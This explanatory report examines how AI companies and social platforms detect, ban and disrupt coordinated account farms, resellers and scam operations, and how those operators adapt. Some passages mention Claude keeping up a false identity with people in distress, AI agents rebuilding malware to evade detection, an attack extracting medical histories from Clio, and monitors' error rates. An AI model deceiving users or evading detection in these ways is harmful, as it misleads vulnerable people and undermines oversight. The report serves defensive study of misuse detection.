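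Some disclosures are more credible because a company that wanted only to advertise its enforcement would have left them out. Anthropic revealed that Claude kept up a false identity with people in distress, and that a reseller it had banned returned within days. OpenAI reported that banned users repeatedly tried to return.

The reports give much more detail about what offenders wrote than about how the company found them. OpenAI says it used "technical and behavioral indicators" to identify the Philippine operation's attempts to return, but doesn't describe them. It has good reason to withhold the details, since scammers who remove em dashes evidently follow public discussion of how to spot AI text. But outsiders then can't test the indicators or check how many honest customers share them.

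Outsiders have found operations that AI companies missed and assessments they got wrong. AkiraBot was active for months before SentinelOne's report led OpenAI to disable an API key. In 2024, OpenAI gave "Stop News" a fairly high rating for influence, largely because British websites seemed to have partnered with it. The French agency VIGINUM and independent researchers later showed that the partnerships were probably fictional. The operation had exploited technical flaws to add its material to the sites without their administrators' knowledge. OpenAI then revised its assessment.

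The companies say almost nothing about wrongful bans in these reports. A case from another field suggests how they could happen. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a group of Russian freelancers who were developing software for military drones, and found that eight of the nine had done only ordinary freelance work. Anthropic doesn't allow use from Russia, so all nine were breaking its rules. In a similar case in a country where Anthropic sells access, banning every account linked to an offender could remove eight colleagues who had done nothing wrong.

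Totals for bans and successful appeals would give some idea of how often companies ban accounts by mistake. A random sample of banned accounts, examined in confidence by independent reviewers, would reveal more. Guru and colleagues' 832 accounts are closer to such a sample than a handful of striking stories, but Anthropic chose them because it had enough detail about what their owners had done. Mistakes are most likely among the accounts it knew less about.

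## Methods for detecting coordinated accounts: registration, payment and behaviour

AI companies publish little about how they connect the accounts they ban. Payment companies and social networks have described their methods in more detail, and an AI provider can collect many of the same signals. Some of these signals are available when a customer opens an account, others when the customer pays, and the rest only once the account is in use.

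### Signals at registration

Usernames that follow the same pattern are one of the simplest signals. Software can replace every letter in a username with L and every digit with D, which turns both "maria.santos84" and "peter.wilson27" into LLLLL.LLLLLLDD. Plenty of honest people use their name and year of birth, so the provider has to compare how common the pattern is in a batch of new accounts with how common it usually is. If 0.5% of new accounts normally have the pattern, a batch of 60 should contain none or perhaps one. Finding 18 matches would suggest that the same person or program had chosen the names.

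A provider can usually tell from carrier records whether a phone number is virtual, but some small businesses use virtual numbers. It can also count how many accounts have used the same number.

A provider counts sign-ups per hour from each IP address, each block of neighbouring addresses and each network operator, then compares the counts with the usual rates. *How to prevent free trial abuse in SaaS and AI products*, a guide from the payment company Stripe, adds the customer's device to these checks. If five accounts have the same browser fingerprint (a combination of details such as the installed fonts), one person may control them all.

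IP addresses are less informative than they seem. In *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks*, Cao, Yang and colleagues (2014) studied about two million malicious accounts on Facebook and Instagram. The accounts had used some 1.2 million addresses, an average of fewer than two accounts per address. A few addresses each served more than 100,000 Facebook users a day. A simple limit on accounts per address would therefore have missed many of the malicious accounts and blocked many honest users. Email domains weren't much more informative, because the malicious accounts used Yahoo, Hotmail and Gmail, as honest users did.

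### Signals from payments

The first digits of a card number identify the issuing bank and often show whether the card is prepaid or virtual. A provider can compare the bank's country with the countries of the phone number and network connection. These countries often differ for exchange students, migrants and employees with a company card, so a mismatch means little by itself.

The number of accounts per card and the share of charges that fail are usually more useful than a single failed charge, since an honest customer may have an expired card. If the cards on forty new accounts all fail on the first billing day, those accounts are probably linked.

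A payment company can also see how a card has been used at other businesses, which an AI provider can't. In *How Stripe Radar helps prevent free trial abuse*, Lin and Wang describe a model that checks whether a card's earlier free trials led to paid subscriptions, whether its charges failed, and whether the customer's email domain is new or temporary. Stripe detected 6.2 times as many abusive trials in February 2026 as in November 2025, and AI companies accounted for much of the increase. In two months, Stripe blocked more than 550,000 trials at four AI companies and estimated the savings at $4.4 million, or $8 per trial.

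Stripe's estimates of repeat sign-ups vary widely. One of its executives told Every, a technology publication, that about 7% of sign-ups at AI companies on its network came from people opening multiple accounts. Stripe's *How AI changes the fight against fraud* puts the share at 14% and mentions one user with 86,000 accounts. A Stripe product announcement puts it at more than one in six. The definitions or dates may differ, and Stripe sells protection against repeat sign-ups.

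The claim that the free-trial model is 90% accurate is hard to interpret without knowing what share of trials were abusive. If 10% were, a model that approved every trial would also be 90% accurate.

Fortune (2026) reports that after one AI company began blocking suspicious trials, the share of trials that led to a paid subscription rose from 1 in 25 to 1 in 3. We can't tell from this increase how many honest people the company blocked. Before the change, four of every 100 trials led to a subscription. If all four customers passed the new checks, the company blocked 88 trials and allowed 12. If it wrongly blocked one of the four, it allowed nine trials, and the share would still be 1 in 3.

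Most people who open repeated free trials probably aren't running scams, so the provider needs other evidence to learn what the linked accounts are for.

### Signals from use

Volume is the number of requests an account sends, or the amount of text it generates, compared with similar customers. Operators can keep each account's volume low by dividing work among many accounts. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 513 open-source projects that repackage free AI access and found that 19% of the routes it traced selected or rotated accounts. A provider therefore has to measure the combined volume of accounts linked by other signals.

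To look for round-the-clock use, a provider can count how many of the week's 168 hours an account sent anything in. Someone who uses a chat account only during a 40-hour working week will be active in roughly 40 of those hours. A chat account active in 160 probably has several users or a program behind it. That much activity is normal for an API account, since software often runs overnight.

Copied prompts are easy to find if only the details change. "Good morning Budi, did you sleep well?" and "Good morning Agus, did you sleep well?" are identical once software removes the names. If someone rewords the greeting, the software can instead compare embeddings, which represent each text's meaning as a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings have similar lists.

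Accounts may be coordinated if they start and stop together more often than honest customers in the same time zone do. The time zone matters because unrelated customers can keep similar hours. Many offices in Jakarta, for example, stop for lunch at about the same time.

### How many flags are right

Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 accounts and 1,000 of them belong to click farms, content farms or scam offices. A test flags 90% of these accounts and 1% of the honest ones. It would correctly flag 900 accounts but also flag 9,990 honest ones, so only about 8% of its flags would be right. Reviewing all 10,890 flagged accounts at ten minutes each would take staff 1,815 hours, close to a year's work for one person.

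The test is quite accurate, but farm accounts are so rare that even a small error rate among honest customers produces most of the flags. Some real monitors have higher error rates. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for hacking requests that caught 93.1% of harmful passages at a setting meant to flag no more than 5% of harmless sessions. At those rates, the provider in the example would get 931 correct flags and up to 49,950 wrong ones, so fewer than 2% of the flags might be right. The comparison is rough because the monitor classifies passages of text, not accounts.

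Links between accounts can greatly improve the result. Suppose the original test is whether an account shares a payment card with several others, and the provider then checks whether it also uses the same prompt template as those accounts and is active during the same hours. Each match again occurs for 90% of farm accounts and 1% of honest ones. The matches are also independent, so an honest account with a shared card is no more likely than other honest accounts to share a template.

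| Matches required | Farm accounts flagged | Honest accounts flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| Card and template | 810 | about 100 | 89% |
| Card, template and hours | 729 | about 1 | 99.9% |

Requiring all three matches means missing 271 farm accounts instead of 100, but it removes almost every false positive.

Real matches are rarely independent, however. Teachers at a language school may share a card, a set of exercises and a timetable. If 500 honest accounts match on all three for such reasons, the provider flags 729 farm accounts and about 501 honest ones, and the share of correct flags falls from 99.9% to 59%. Adding a signal such as a shared IP address would hardly help, because people who work in the same office would match on that too. The changing names in a romance scam's greetings would be a more useful sign.

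### SynchroTrap and accounts that act together

Facebook faced the same problem with fake likes and followers. Cao and colleagues developed SynchroTrap and deployed it there to find accounts that repeatedly do the same thing at about the same time.

The method records each action as a user, a time and a "constraint", which is something the attacker's budget or task makes hard to vary. For fake followers, the constraint is the Instagram account they follow, because the customer has paid for followers on that account. For spam photos, it is the IP address used to upload them. Two actions match if they have the same constraint and occur within a set period, such as an hour.

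SynchroTrap then calculates how similar two accounts are over a longer period, such as a week:

similarity = matching actions ÷ (first account's actions + second account's actions − matching actions)

This measure, known as Jaccard similarity, ranges from 0 to 1. If one account follows 40 people, another follows 50, and 30 people are followed by both, the accounts follow 60 different people in total, so their similarity is 30 ÷ 60, or 0.5.

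The system links every pair of accounts whose similarity exceeds a threshold. Accounts connected through a chain of links form a cluster, even if those at opposite ends have little in common. Facebook's security team kept only the larger clusters after finding that almost every account in a cluster of more than 200 was malicious.

Comparing every pair among a million accounts takes about 500 billion comparisons, and Facebook had hundreds of millions of users. SynchroTrap reduces the work by comparing only accounts that share a constraint, such as an IP address or target. It does this one day at a time and combines the results each week.

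In August 2013, SynchroTrap flagged more than two million accounts in 1,156 campaigns. Facebook's security staff checked random samples to estimate precision, the share of flagged accounts that were malicious.

| Activity | Campaigns | Accounts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook page likes | 201 | 730,000 | 99.0% |
| Instagram follows | 531 | 589,000 | 99.7% |
| App installations | 74 | 164,000 | 100% |
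| Photo uploads | 29 | 120,000 | 100% |
| Logins | 321 | 564,000 | 100% |

Even with 99.0% precision, about 7,300 of the accounts that SynchroTrap flagged for page likes would have been honest. But Facebook's existing methods had caught only 13% of the accounts that SynchroTrap identified for likes, follows and logins. The researchers give no estimate of how many malicious accounts SynchroTrap missed.

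Some of the malicious accounts belonged to real people. In a sample of those that had installed rogue apps, malware had compromised 43%, and attackers had tricked the owners of another 21% into giving up their login details. Only 29% were fake. The published percentages all match multiples of one fourteenth, so the sample may have been as small as 14 accounts. Still, a coordinated cluster found by an AI provider could consist of stolen accounts, whose owners would need help more than a ban.

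A firm with sixty chat accounts would have fallen below Facebook's 200-account threshold. An AI provider could set a lower threshold, but smaller clusters are more likely to be school classes or offices. The provider would also need a different constraint, because a request to a language model has no equivalent of the page that receives a like. The constraint might be a prompt template or the web address that a batch of spam messages advertises.

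### Deep Entity Classification and an account's surroundings

Facebook later built a system that judges an account mainly by what it is connected to. *Deep Entity Classification* (Xu, Goossen and colleagues, 2021) explains that a spammer can easily change how many friend requests an account sends, but has much less control over how many its friends send.

A direct feature describes a single entity, such as the age of an account. A deep feature summarises the direct features of connected entities, such as the average age of the accounts of a user's friends or the number of accounts registered from the same IP address. Deep Entity Classification (DEC) follows these connections for two steps, for example from a user to a group and then to the group's photos. For each feature, it calculates averages, percentiles and measures of variety across up to 50 neighbours, producing more than 20,000 numbers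 per account.

Facebook had only 240,000 training accounts with labels from human reviewers, too few to learn from so many features. The engineers therefore trained DEC in two stages:

1. A neural network learned from more than 30 million accounts that users had reported or that simpler rules and attack signatures had flagged, together with a much larger set of presumably honest ones. In a sample, 90% to 95% of these rough labels were correct. The network learned to condense the 20,000 features into 32 numbers.
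2. A set of decision trees used those 32 numbers and the reviewers' labels to judge whether an account was abusive.

DEC's main task was to find abusive accounts that had passed Facebook's earlier checks, which had already removed the easy cases. Facebook took down 1.3 billion abusive accounts in the last quarter of 2020, most within minutes of registration, according to a presentation by Xu and colleagues. DEC found 50% of the abusive accounts that remained, at 95% precision. A version with only one training stage found 22%, and a model that used only each account's own behaviour never reached 95% precision.

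Half of the accounts in this test were abusive, compared with about one in 20 on Facebook. If the engineers calculated precision directly from the test, the same threshold would wrongly flag about 2.6% of honest accounts, and only about half of the accounts it flagged on Facebook would be abusive. In live use, reviewers found precision of at least 97% throughout a month, so Facebook probably applied a stricter threshold or had corrected for the difference in abuse rates.

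During that month, an average of 3.8% of active accounts were abusive. The engineers estimated that without DEC the share would have been 5.2%, which means DEC reduced it by an estimated 27%. They calculated the 5.2% by adding the accounts DEC had caught to those still on the site. This assumes that no other system would have caught the accounts DEC did and that their owners wouldn't have opened replacements.

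DEC took a lot of computing power, about 0.7% of Facebook's total processing capacity. The company's overall use still fell, because the abusive accounts DEC removed had used more.

An AI provider has no network of friends to examine. It could calculate similar features from cards, devices and IP addresses, such as the percentage of a card's other accounts that it has already banned. But many AI customers would have few such connections, and DEC works less well for isolated accounts. Xu and colleagues think this matters little on Facebook, because an isolated account there affects few people. It would matter much more to an AI provider, because an isolated account can still be used to spam many people. AkiraBot, for example, generated its spam with just two API keys.

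### Clio and later tools

Unlike Facebook, an AI provider can examine the work its customers ask for. In Anthropic's Clio, a model first writes a short summary of each conversation, such as "the user wants search keywords about a product". The system turns each summary into an embedding and groups similar ones with k-means. This method assigns each embedding to the nearest of a chosen number of centres, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups settle. A model then gives each group a title and description, and analysts explore the groups on a map.

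Besides the search-spam accounts, Anthropic's *Clio* paper describes a cluster of accounts that used the same complex prompt for sexually explicit role-play, and several accounts that were reselling access. Some of these operations varied their wording enough to evade a simple text search, but Clio grouped them by meaning.

In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. The test didn't measure how well Clio finds coordinated accounts. Clio is cheap to run, at $48.81 per 100,000 conversations.

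A romance scam would probably be harder to find than search spam. Sixty accounts that translate greetings could go unnoticed in a cluster of thousands of honest people doing the same. Using Clio, Anthropic also found that its automatic classifiers often missed sexually explicit material when the user asked for a translation. A provider might do better by first linking accounts through payment cards and timing, then clustering only those accounts' conversations. Clio alone would also miss businesses with zero data retention, because Anthropic excludes them from its analysis.

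Anthropic renamed the tool Anthropic Insights in 2026 and let three outside institutions use it to study how people ordinarily use Claude, according to its account of the pilot. After the copying campaigns by Chinese AI companies, Anthropic announced separate tools for detecting patterns of behaviour in API traffic and coordinated activity across large numbers of accounts. It gave no error rates, so outsiders can't compare these tools with SynchroTrap or DEC.

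### Honest customers who look like farms

Location is a weak signal even when farms cluster in one country. In the earlier example, suppose that 40% of the farm accounts but only 4% of the honest ones are in Vietnam. A Vietnamese account would then be about ten times as likely as the average account to belong to a farm. But Vietnam would have 400 farm accounts and 39,960 honest ones, so 99% of its accounts would be honest. The same arithmetic applies to Indonesia and Nigeria.

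People in poorer countries may be more likely to pay with prepaid cards, share a device or connect through a mobile network that puts thousands of customers behind one IP address. A rule against any of these could penalise them much as a rule against their country would, even if the provider doesn't use location directly.

Facebook removed each user's age, gender and country from DEC to avoid some of this unfairness. Xu and colleagues found no group for which the system performed significantly differently, though they warned that differences could appear after retraining. Some geographic information may have remained, because they list an IP address's country as an example of a feature. Facebook also watches certain groups for sudden increases in false positives. An AI provider could do the same by having staff review a random sample of flagged accounts in each country. It could also compare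 customers with others on the same kind of network, so that sixty sign-ups through a busy Nigerian mobile operator wouldn't seem unusual.

Marketing agencies can also resemble farms, especially if they put every subscription on one card. Content can help to tell them apart, because an agency's messages to a shop's customers normally name the shop, while romance scammers use invented names and life stories. But content checks make mistakes too. Clio's researchers found that Anthropic's classifiers had wrongly flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters and requests for help with CVs, perhaps because those requests contained so much personal information.

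Facebook lets users whom DEC has flagged complete a challenge or ask for human review, so that wrongful flags can be corrected. *Evaluating Changes to Fake Account Verification Systems* (Kozlov, Yuen and colleagues, 2020) studies how the company could assess changes to such checks. Passing a challenge doesn't prove that a customer is honest. SynchroTrap caught 5% to 15% of its detected accounts a second time, in some cases because attackers or the owners of hijacked accounts had passed the challenge.

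### What monitoring reveals about everyone else

Software that clusters conversations has to process those of honest customers too. When Anthropic uses Clio for research, it tells the summarising model to leave out private details and discards clusters with too few accounts. Anthropic promises on its privacy page that this use gives employees no access to raw conversations.

Safety investigations drop the minimum cluster size and the final privacy check because investigators need to find particular accounts. A small number of authorised staff can also read flagged conversations. Customers who have read only the promise about research may not realise this.

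Even the research version may protect people less well than Anthropic intended. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio containing artificial medical conversations. Knowing only a person's age, gender and one symptom, they could extract the medical history from up to 65% of these conversations, almost always correctly.

Anthropic acknowledged the general risk and said it was exploring better filters. In a later audit, outside testers failed to identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not consider an attacker with the abilities and motives they had assumed. They doubt that filters will be enough without a formal privacy guarantee, which some other systems have. Such a guarantee suits published statistics better than enforcement, where the aim is to identify particular accounts.

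A provider can intrude less by first checking the payment and timing records it already holds. In the earlier example, staff would open about 910 accounts if they read conversations only when an account matched others on both card and hours, compared with 10,890 if they relied on the card alone. Payment and timing records are also personal, but they reveal much less than a conversation about an illness.

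### How farms respond

Cao and colleagues argue that adapting to a new detection method costs farms money, because they have to buy more accounts and addresses or work more slowly, and their customers often set deadlines. After SynchroTrap's first month, the number of accounts it caught for page likes and Instagram follows fell, then settled at around 100,000 a week. The researchers suggest that attackers couldn't replace their accounts or had paused to protect them. Some may also have learned to avoid detection.

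The researchers also proved that SynchroTrap limits how many accounts can act on one target without detection, but with their example settings of one-hour periods over a week, that limit is about 2 × 10⁴⁹ accounts. Facebook kept its real settings secret, and the true limit may be far lower, but the proof doesn't show that the system would stop a patient attacker in practice.

The evidence for DEC is somewhat better. Facebook had seen attackers adapt to earlier systems within hours, but it received no reports of this after introducing DEC. DEC's performance also remained stable during the month that Xu and colleagues studied. They credit its deep features, which depend on many people and objects outside an attacker's control. An AI provider has fewer connections to examine, so it might not get the same protection.

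AI can also help attackers adapt to detection faster. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products detected its malware, then rebuilt the malware until the products no longer detected it. Most scam offices have nothing like that expertise, but they could buy a tool from someone who has it.

Defences that track users over time depend on recognising them when they return. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) acknowledges that attackers could evade these defences by changing accounts, but that opening and switching between accounts may itself create unusual patterns. The paper suggests stronger identity or payment checks to make disposable accounts harder to obtain. Such checks could also keep out honest customers who have no passport or bank card.

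## Experiments in blocking farms and cutting off their payments

Between 2012 and 2017, a few research teams worked with Twitter, Google, Facebook and Instagram to measure how quickly sellers of fake accounts and likes adapted when a company acted against them. These sellers hid behind proxies and replaced lost accounts, much as resellers of AI access do now. Other teams traced the banks that collected money for spam shops.

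### A mass suspension on Twitter

According to Krebs on Security (2013), Twitter used to suspend fake accounts only after they had sent spam. Thomas, McCoy and colleagues (2013), in *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts*, tried to catch these accounts earlier. With Twitter's permission, they bought 121,027 accounts from 27 sellers over ten months, usually 1,000 at a time. The median price was 4 cents per account, and sellers delivered 70% of the orders within a day.

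The researchers used these accounts to build a detector that recognised each seller's naming habits and sign-up software. It flagged several million of the accounts registered over a year. Twitter first suspended 10,000 of them and checked for complaints before suspending larger batches. The suspensions removed both the sellers' stock and accounts that spammers had already bought. The researchers estimate that Twitter removed 95% of the fake accounts the 27 sellers had registered.

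The team then bought accounts again, this time 14,067 from ten of the largest sellers. Twitter had already suspended 90% of them by the time they arrived. One seller complained that everybody's stock was gone, and another stopped offering Twitter accounts on its website. Two weeks later, the team bought another 6,879 accounts, and 54% were already suspended on arrival.

After the suspension, the sellers delivered as fast as before and hardly raised their prices, but the advertised price did not reflect the suspension's full effect. A buyer who paid 4 cents per account and could use one in ten was paying 40 cents for a working account. Two weeks later, a working account cost about 9 cents, still roughly twice the old price. Some sellers replaced accounts that died within 48 hours, so they may have borne part of this cost.

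The published results end there, so we don't know when the market fully recovered. The second purchase may also have included accounts left over from the suspended stock. If so, the 54% understates how well the sellers' fresh accounts were surviving. Because Twitter acted against all 27 sellers at once, the researchers had no untouched sellers for comparison.

The sellers were also less independent than they looked. One freelancer's naming pattern matched accounts from nine other sellers, and several sellers' patterns changed at the same time in October and January. They probably used the same software or resold each other's accounts. This helps explain how one detector could wipe out so many sellers' stock in a single operation, but it also means that a software update could let all of them restock.

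The owners of only 0.08% of the suspended accounts asked for them back, and Twitter's staff judged that 93% of those requests came from fraudsters. That is 800 requests per million suspensions, 56 of them genuine. The researchers counted the genuine requests as the number of mistaken suspensions, which assumes that every honest owner noticed the suspension and complained, but owners who had stopped using Twitter would have done neither.

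### Phone numbers for Google accounts

Google asked many new users to verify a phone number, which was the most expensive of the usual sign-up checks to defeat. *Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse* (Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues) lists the prices of defeating the others. People would solve 1,000 CAPTCHAs for 70 cents, and 1,000 Russian email accounts cost $5, so passing the CAPTCHA and email checks cost less than a cent per account. Accounts with a verified phone number sold for 10 to 100 times as much as those without one.

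*Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts* (Iatskiv, Grier and McCoy, 2014) describes how sellers reduced the cost of phone verification. The researchers bought 4,695 phone-verified Google accounts over ten months and examined a random sample of 300,000 that Google provided. Many sellers got their numbers from free internet phone services. The market price of a verified account fell by 30% to 40%, until Google began penalising verifications from the phone companies that sellers abused most.

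This observation of the market had no control group, so other changes may have contributed to the price movements. The mechanism is still plausible, because a phone check costs a fraudster only as much as the cheapest number the company accepts, and Google had been accepting free numbers.

### Like-exchange networks on Facebook

The most detailed record of sellers adapting comes from a 2017 study of Facebook, *Measuring and Mitigating OAuth Access Token Abuse by Collusion Networks* (Farooqi, Zaffar and colleagues). It examined websites whose members exchanged likes. A member gave the website an access token, a code that lets an app act on a user's behalf, and the website used it to like other members' posts. In return, the member received likes from strangers.

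The researchers joined the websites with 22 accounts of their own, asked for likes on more than 11,000 posts, and received 2.7 million likes from about a million different accounts. Most of those accounts belonged to real people whom Facebook wanted to keep, so it ruled out a mass ban. It also left alone the apps whose tokens the websites exploited, because one of those apps, made by the phone company HTC, had about a million daily users.

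Instead, Facebook tried narrower measures over about ten weeks in 2016. The researchers kept requesting likes to see how the measures affected the websites. The table covers two of the largest, official-liker.net and hublaa.me.

| Facebook's measure | Likes per post from official-liker.net | Likes per post from hublaa.me |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the actions allowed per token by more than 90% | Fell from over 400 to under 200, then began to recover after about a week | No change |
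| Cancelled half the tokens the researchers had seen | Fell from 350 to 275, then rose again | Fell from 320 to 250, then rose again |
| Cancelled all tokens seen so far, and half of the new ones each day | Settled at around 100 | Fell sharply, then began to recover |
| Cancelled all newly seen tokens each day | Stayed between 110 and 192 | Declined; the site closed for six days and returned at about 120 |
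| Limited the likes from each IP address | Stopped at once | Continued |
| Blocked likes from two hosting networks | Had already stopped | Stopped |

The measures against tokens failed because members kept supplying new ones. The researchers could identify a member only when that person's account liked one of their posts, and people joined or returned faster than the researchers could identify them. Facebook also tried SynchroTrap, which detects groups of accounts that act similarly at around the same time. It had no major effect because the websites used different accounts for each post and spread each account's likes over time. On hublaa.me, 76% of the accounts that liked the researchers' posts did so only once.

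The sites had many tokens but far fewer computers to use them from. Official-liker.net sent most of its likes from a few IP addresses. Hublaa.me used more than 6,000 addresses, all in two hosting networks known for tolerating abuse. Facebook blocked likes from those two networks only if they were made through the vulnerable apps, so the block interfered with little else. More than six months later, the measures were still working and no major app developer had complained.

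Facebook again had no comparison group, and it added each measure to the earlier ones, so the cancelled tokens may have weakened the websites before the final blocks. Still, official-liker.net kept operating through weeks of cancellations and stopped immediately when the limits on IP addresses began, so those limits were probably the cause.

Farooqi and colleagues warned that the websites could come back by using proxies in many different networks. Resellers of AI access already use residential proxies this way, so an AI provider shouldn't expect a block on two networks to last six months. It is more useful to look for whatever the operator can't easily replace, which for a reseller might be the server that distributes customers' requests among its accounts or the supplier who registers those accounts.

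### Blocking at once or removing later on Instagram

Instagram allowed researchers to run a controlled experiment. *Following Their Footsteps* (DeKoven, Pottinger and colleagues, 2018) examined five services that asked customers for their Instagram passwords and then operated their accounts. Three of the services used the accounts to follow and like strangers, hoping that some would follow or like them back. The other two made customers' accounts follow and like each other.

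This was a large business. Boostgram, a service of the first kind, had about 3,000 paying accounts at $99 a month. Hublaagram, which sold likes from other customers, took in an estimated $880,000 or more a month, although only about 5% of its million users paid anything.

The researchers divided Instagram accounts into ten equal groups. In one group, Instagram immediately blocked the services' excess likes and follows. In another, it let the excess follows through and quietly removed them a day later. It took no action in a third group, the control. Activity counted as excess when it exceeded what 99% of ordinary accounts on the same network produced in a day, or a lower limit on networks that carried only the services' traffic.

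During the six-week test, all the services noticed when Instagram blocked their follows. They cut their activity to just below the limit almost immediately and kept testing where the limit was, apparently with software written for the purpose. Only Hublaagram reacted when Instagram blocked likes, and it took three weeks to do so. None of the services reacted to the delayed removals.

The services might have overlooked a measure that affected so few customers, so the team extended the test to 90% of accounts. They used delayed removal for about a week, then blocking for a week. In the example the researchers show, Boostgram again ignored the removals and adapted to the blocks.

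Both measures reduced the number of follows that remained on Instagram to the limit, but delayed removal did not show the services what Instagram could detect. Customers may still have received part of what they had paid for, because a stranger who followed them back within the day would presumably have stayed a follower after the removal. That would help explain why customers did not complain enough for the services to notice.

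Instagram kept blocking likes and delaying the removal of follows for several more months. All the services escaped the blocks by moving their likes to other networks, one of them through a large collection of proxies. Two related services later moved their follows back to the network where Instagram was deleting them every day.

DeKoven and colleagues conclude that delayed measures work better than blocking in the long run because they provoke less adaptation. Their results are slightly more favourable to blocking than this conclusion suggests. After a few months of blocking, Hublaagram, the biggest earner in the study, could no longer deliver likes reliably, listed everything as "out of stock" and stopped taking customers' money.

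An AI provider can't remove a scam message a day after the model has written it. The provider can delay a ban so that the operator can't tell which request led to it, but more messages reach victims each day it waits. Delay makes more sense against operations that write fake product reviews than against those that steal people's savings.

### The market several years later

These experiments did not end the trade. For *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, Bergmanis-Korāts and Haiduchyk (2024) spent 58 euros in August and September 2024 on fake engagement for 44 posts on six social networks. They received more than 24,000 likes, comments, shares and views, 93% of them within a day. Four weeks later, 86% of the total engagement remained, and the social networks had removed an average of only 15% of the fake accounts that the researchers had identified.

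X, formerly Twitter, removed half, a much better result than the others achieved. Yet the price of a fake X account had fallen to less than a quarter of its 2022 level, the largest drop of any network in the test. The lower price doesn't prove that enforcement had weakened, because demand may also have fallen.

The differences between platforms were clearer over a longer period. When the researchers rechecked the accounts they had reported to the companies in 2022, about 11% of those on X were still active, compared with between 82% and 95% on YouTube and TikTok. Slow removal eventually reduces the number of fake accounts, but it does little to counter fake engagement on a post's first day, when most people see it.

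### The banks behind spam

Accounts are a small expense for the businesses that use them. Thomas and colleagues estimate that the 27 sellers they studied made a total of $127,000 to $459,000 from Twitter accounts in a year, while spam and fake antivirus operations made tens of millions. To collect that money, a spam business needed a way to take payments from the public.

In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) looked for the part of the spam business that would be hardest to replace. They collected three months of spam, recorded the web addresses and servers it led to, and made more than 100 purchases to find out which banks received the money. A handful of banks processed the payments for 95% of the medicines, replica goods and software that the spam advertised.

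A shop that loses its web address can register a new one in minutes for a few dollars, but replacing card processing is harder. The shop has to find another bank, present a company that looks legitimate and pass the bank's checks. Few banks want such customers, since card networks like Visa can fine banks for processing illegal sales. The shop may also lose money held by its old bank, because banks often hold back part of a risky merchant's revenue for months to cover refunds.

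Losing card payments can cost a service like Boostgram far more than losing accounts. Boostgram's revenue was about $300,000 a month, or $10,000 a day, so ten days without card payments would put up to $100,000 at risk. Replacing 10,000 Twitter accounts at the 2013 price of 4 cents each would cost $400. Some customers would wait and pay later, so this comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference. Even if nine out of ten did, the lost revenue would still be 25 times the cost of the accounts.

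*Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) followed two years of real attempts to cut off payments for counterfeit medicines and software. Brand owners made test purchases, identified the merchant's bank from the card transaction and complained to the card network, which pressed the bank to close the account. Merchants looked for new banks and began screening orders to keep out test buyers.

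Persistence mattered a great deal because a merchant could survive one closure by switching to a second bank. A brand owner who kept buying and complaining could make each new account short-lived, and some counterfeit-software businesses stopped selling under that pressure. Because the brand owners chose their own targets, this wasn't a controlled experiment, and the merchants they pursued hardest may have differed from the rest.

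### Which payments an AI provider can affect

An AI provider mainly sees the payments a farm makes, not the ones it receives. It can refuse the virtual card that a scam office uses for its subscription, but such cards, like the accounts themselves, are cheap and easy to replace. The payments worth cutting off usually go through companies other than the AI provider.

For a content farm, the closest equivalent to the spammer's bank is an advertising system or a social network's bonus scheme. A farm that loses its advertising account can apply again under another name, so Google or Meta would have to be as persistent as the brand owners.

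The studio behind the fake dating apps apparently knew that its payment route was vulnerable. Anthropic found that the apps contained a browser that sent customers' payments to outside processors, and that the studio could use its server to hide this feature while Apple or Google reviewed an app. Anthropic could ban the studio's accounts, but only the processors and app stores could stop the sale of coins. If a provider finds such a processor's name in a customer's code, reporting it could hurt the business more than banning another batch of accounts.

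The spam studies concerned shops that sold goods to willing customers by card, and cutting off payments may be harder for other operations. A romance scammer can ask for a bank transfer or cryptocurrency, and may use a different person's bank account for each victim, so there might be no small group of banks to complain to. A click farm that sells to local customers through domestic payment apps may also be out of reach of the international card networks.

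### Bans, appeals and identity checks at AI companies

AI providers publish far less about the effects of enforcement than Instagram and Facebook let researchers publish. Anthropic's transparency pages give the number of banned accounts, appeals and successful appeals. These totals help readers judge how much enforcement the company does, but not how much misuse it prevents. A scam office that loses one account every day and replaces it the same evening adds 30 bans to the monthly total without missing a day of work, and the total falls if the provider stops that office for good.

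Appeals are also hard to interpret. A low success rate could mean that a company makes few mistakes, that staff reject honest customers, or that sellers file many false appeals. At Twitter, fraudsters made most of the requests for reinstatement.

Anthropic checks the identity of suspected resellers and of accounts in unsupported countries. Like the measures Google used against suspicious phone numbers, these checks make new accounts more expensive. Anthropic gives no figures for how many accounts pass, fail or abandon the checks.

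A high failure rate among suspected resellers wouldn't prove that the identity check singles them out, because some honest customers have no passport and others don't want to send a selfie to an AI company. Resellers can also pay real people to pass. Anthropic could learn more by giving the same check to a small random sample of ordinary customers. If 20% of ordinary customers and 25% of suspected resellers abandoned it, the check would mostly be an obstacle for everyone. Rates of 5% and 90% would suggest that it mainly stops resellers.

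The biology reseller's return is the best-documented recovery from an AI company's ban. The reseller was back within days, even though Anthropic and its partners had also taken down the networks that relayed its requests. Within weeks, its developers were using ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities.

The platform's customers could also still reach Claude through other companies with zero data retention, so Anthropic's ban had interrupted the developers more than the service they ran. Similarly, when tokens were cancelled at Facebook, the websites kept running because they had others. A small scam office might take longer to recover than the biology platform, which had wealthy institutions among its users, but no AI company has published recovery times for such offices.

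Another of Anthropic's biology cases suggests that operators don't replace everything after a ban. Someone had created a reseller's account with a random email address shortly before using it, so the account had no history. But the operator logged in through proxies that a banned account farm had also used. As on Facebook, the network connection outlasted the accounts. A shared proxy is weaker evidence of a link than it would have been in 2016, since unrelated customers may rent the same one.

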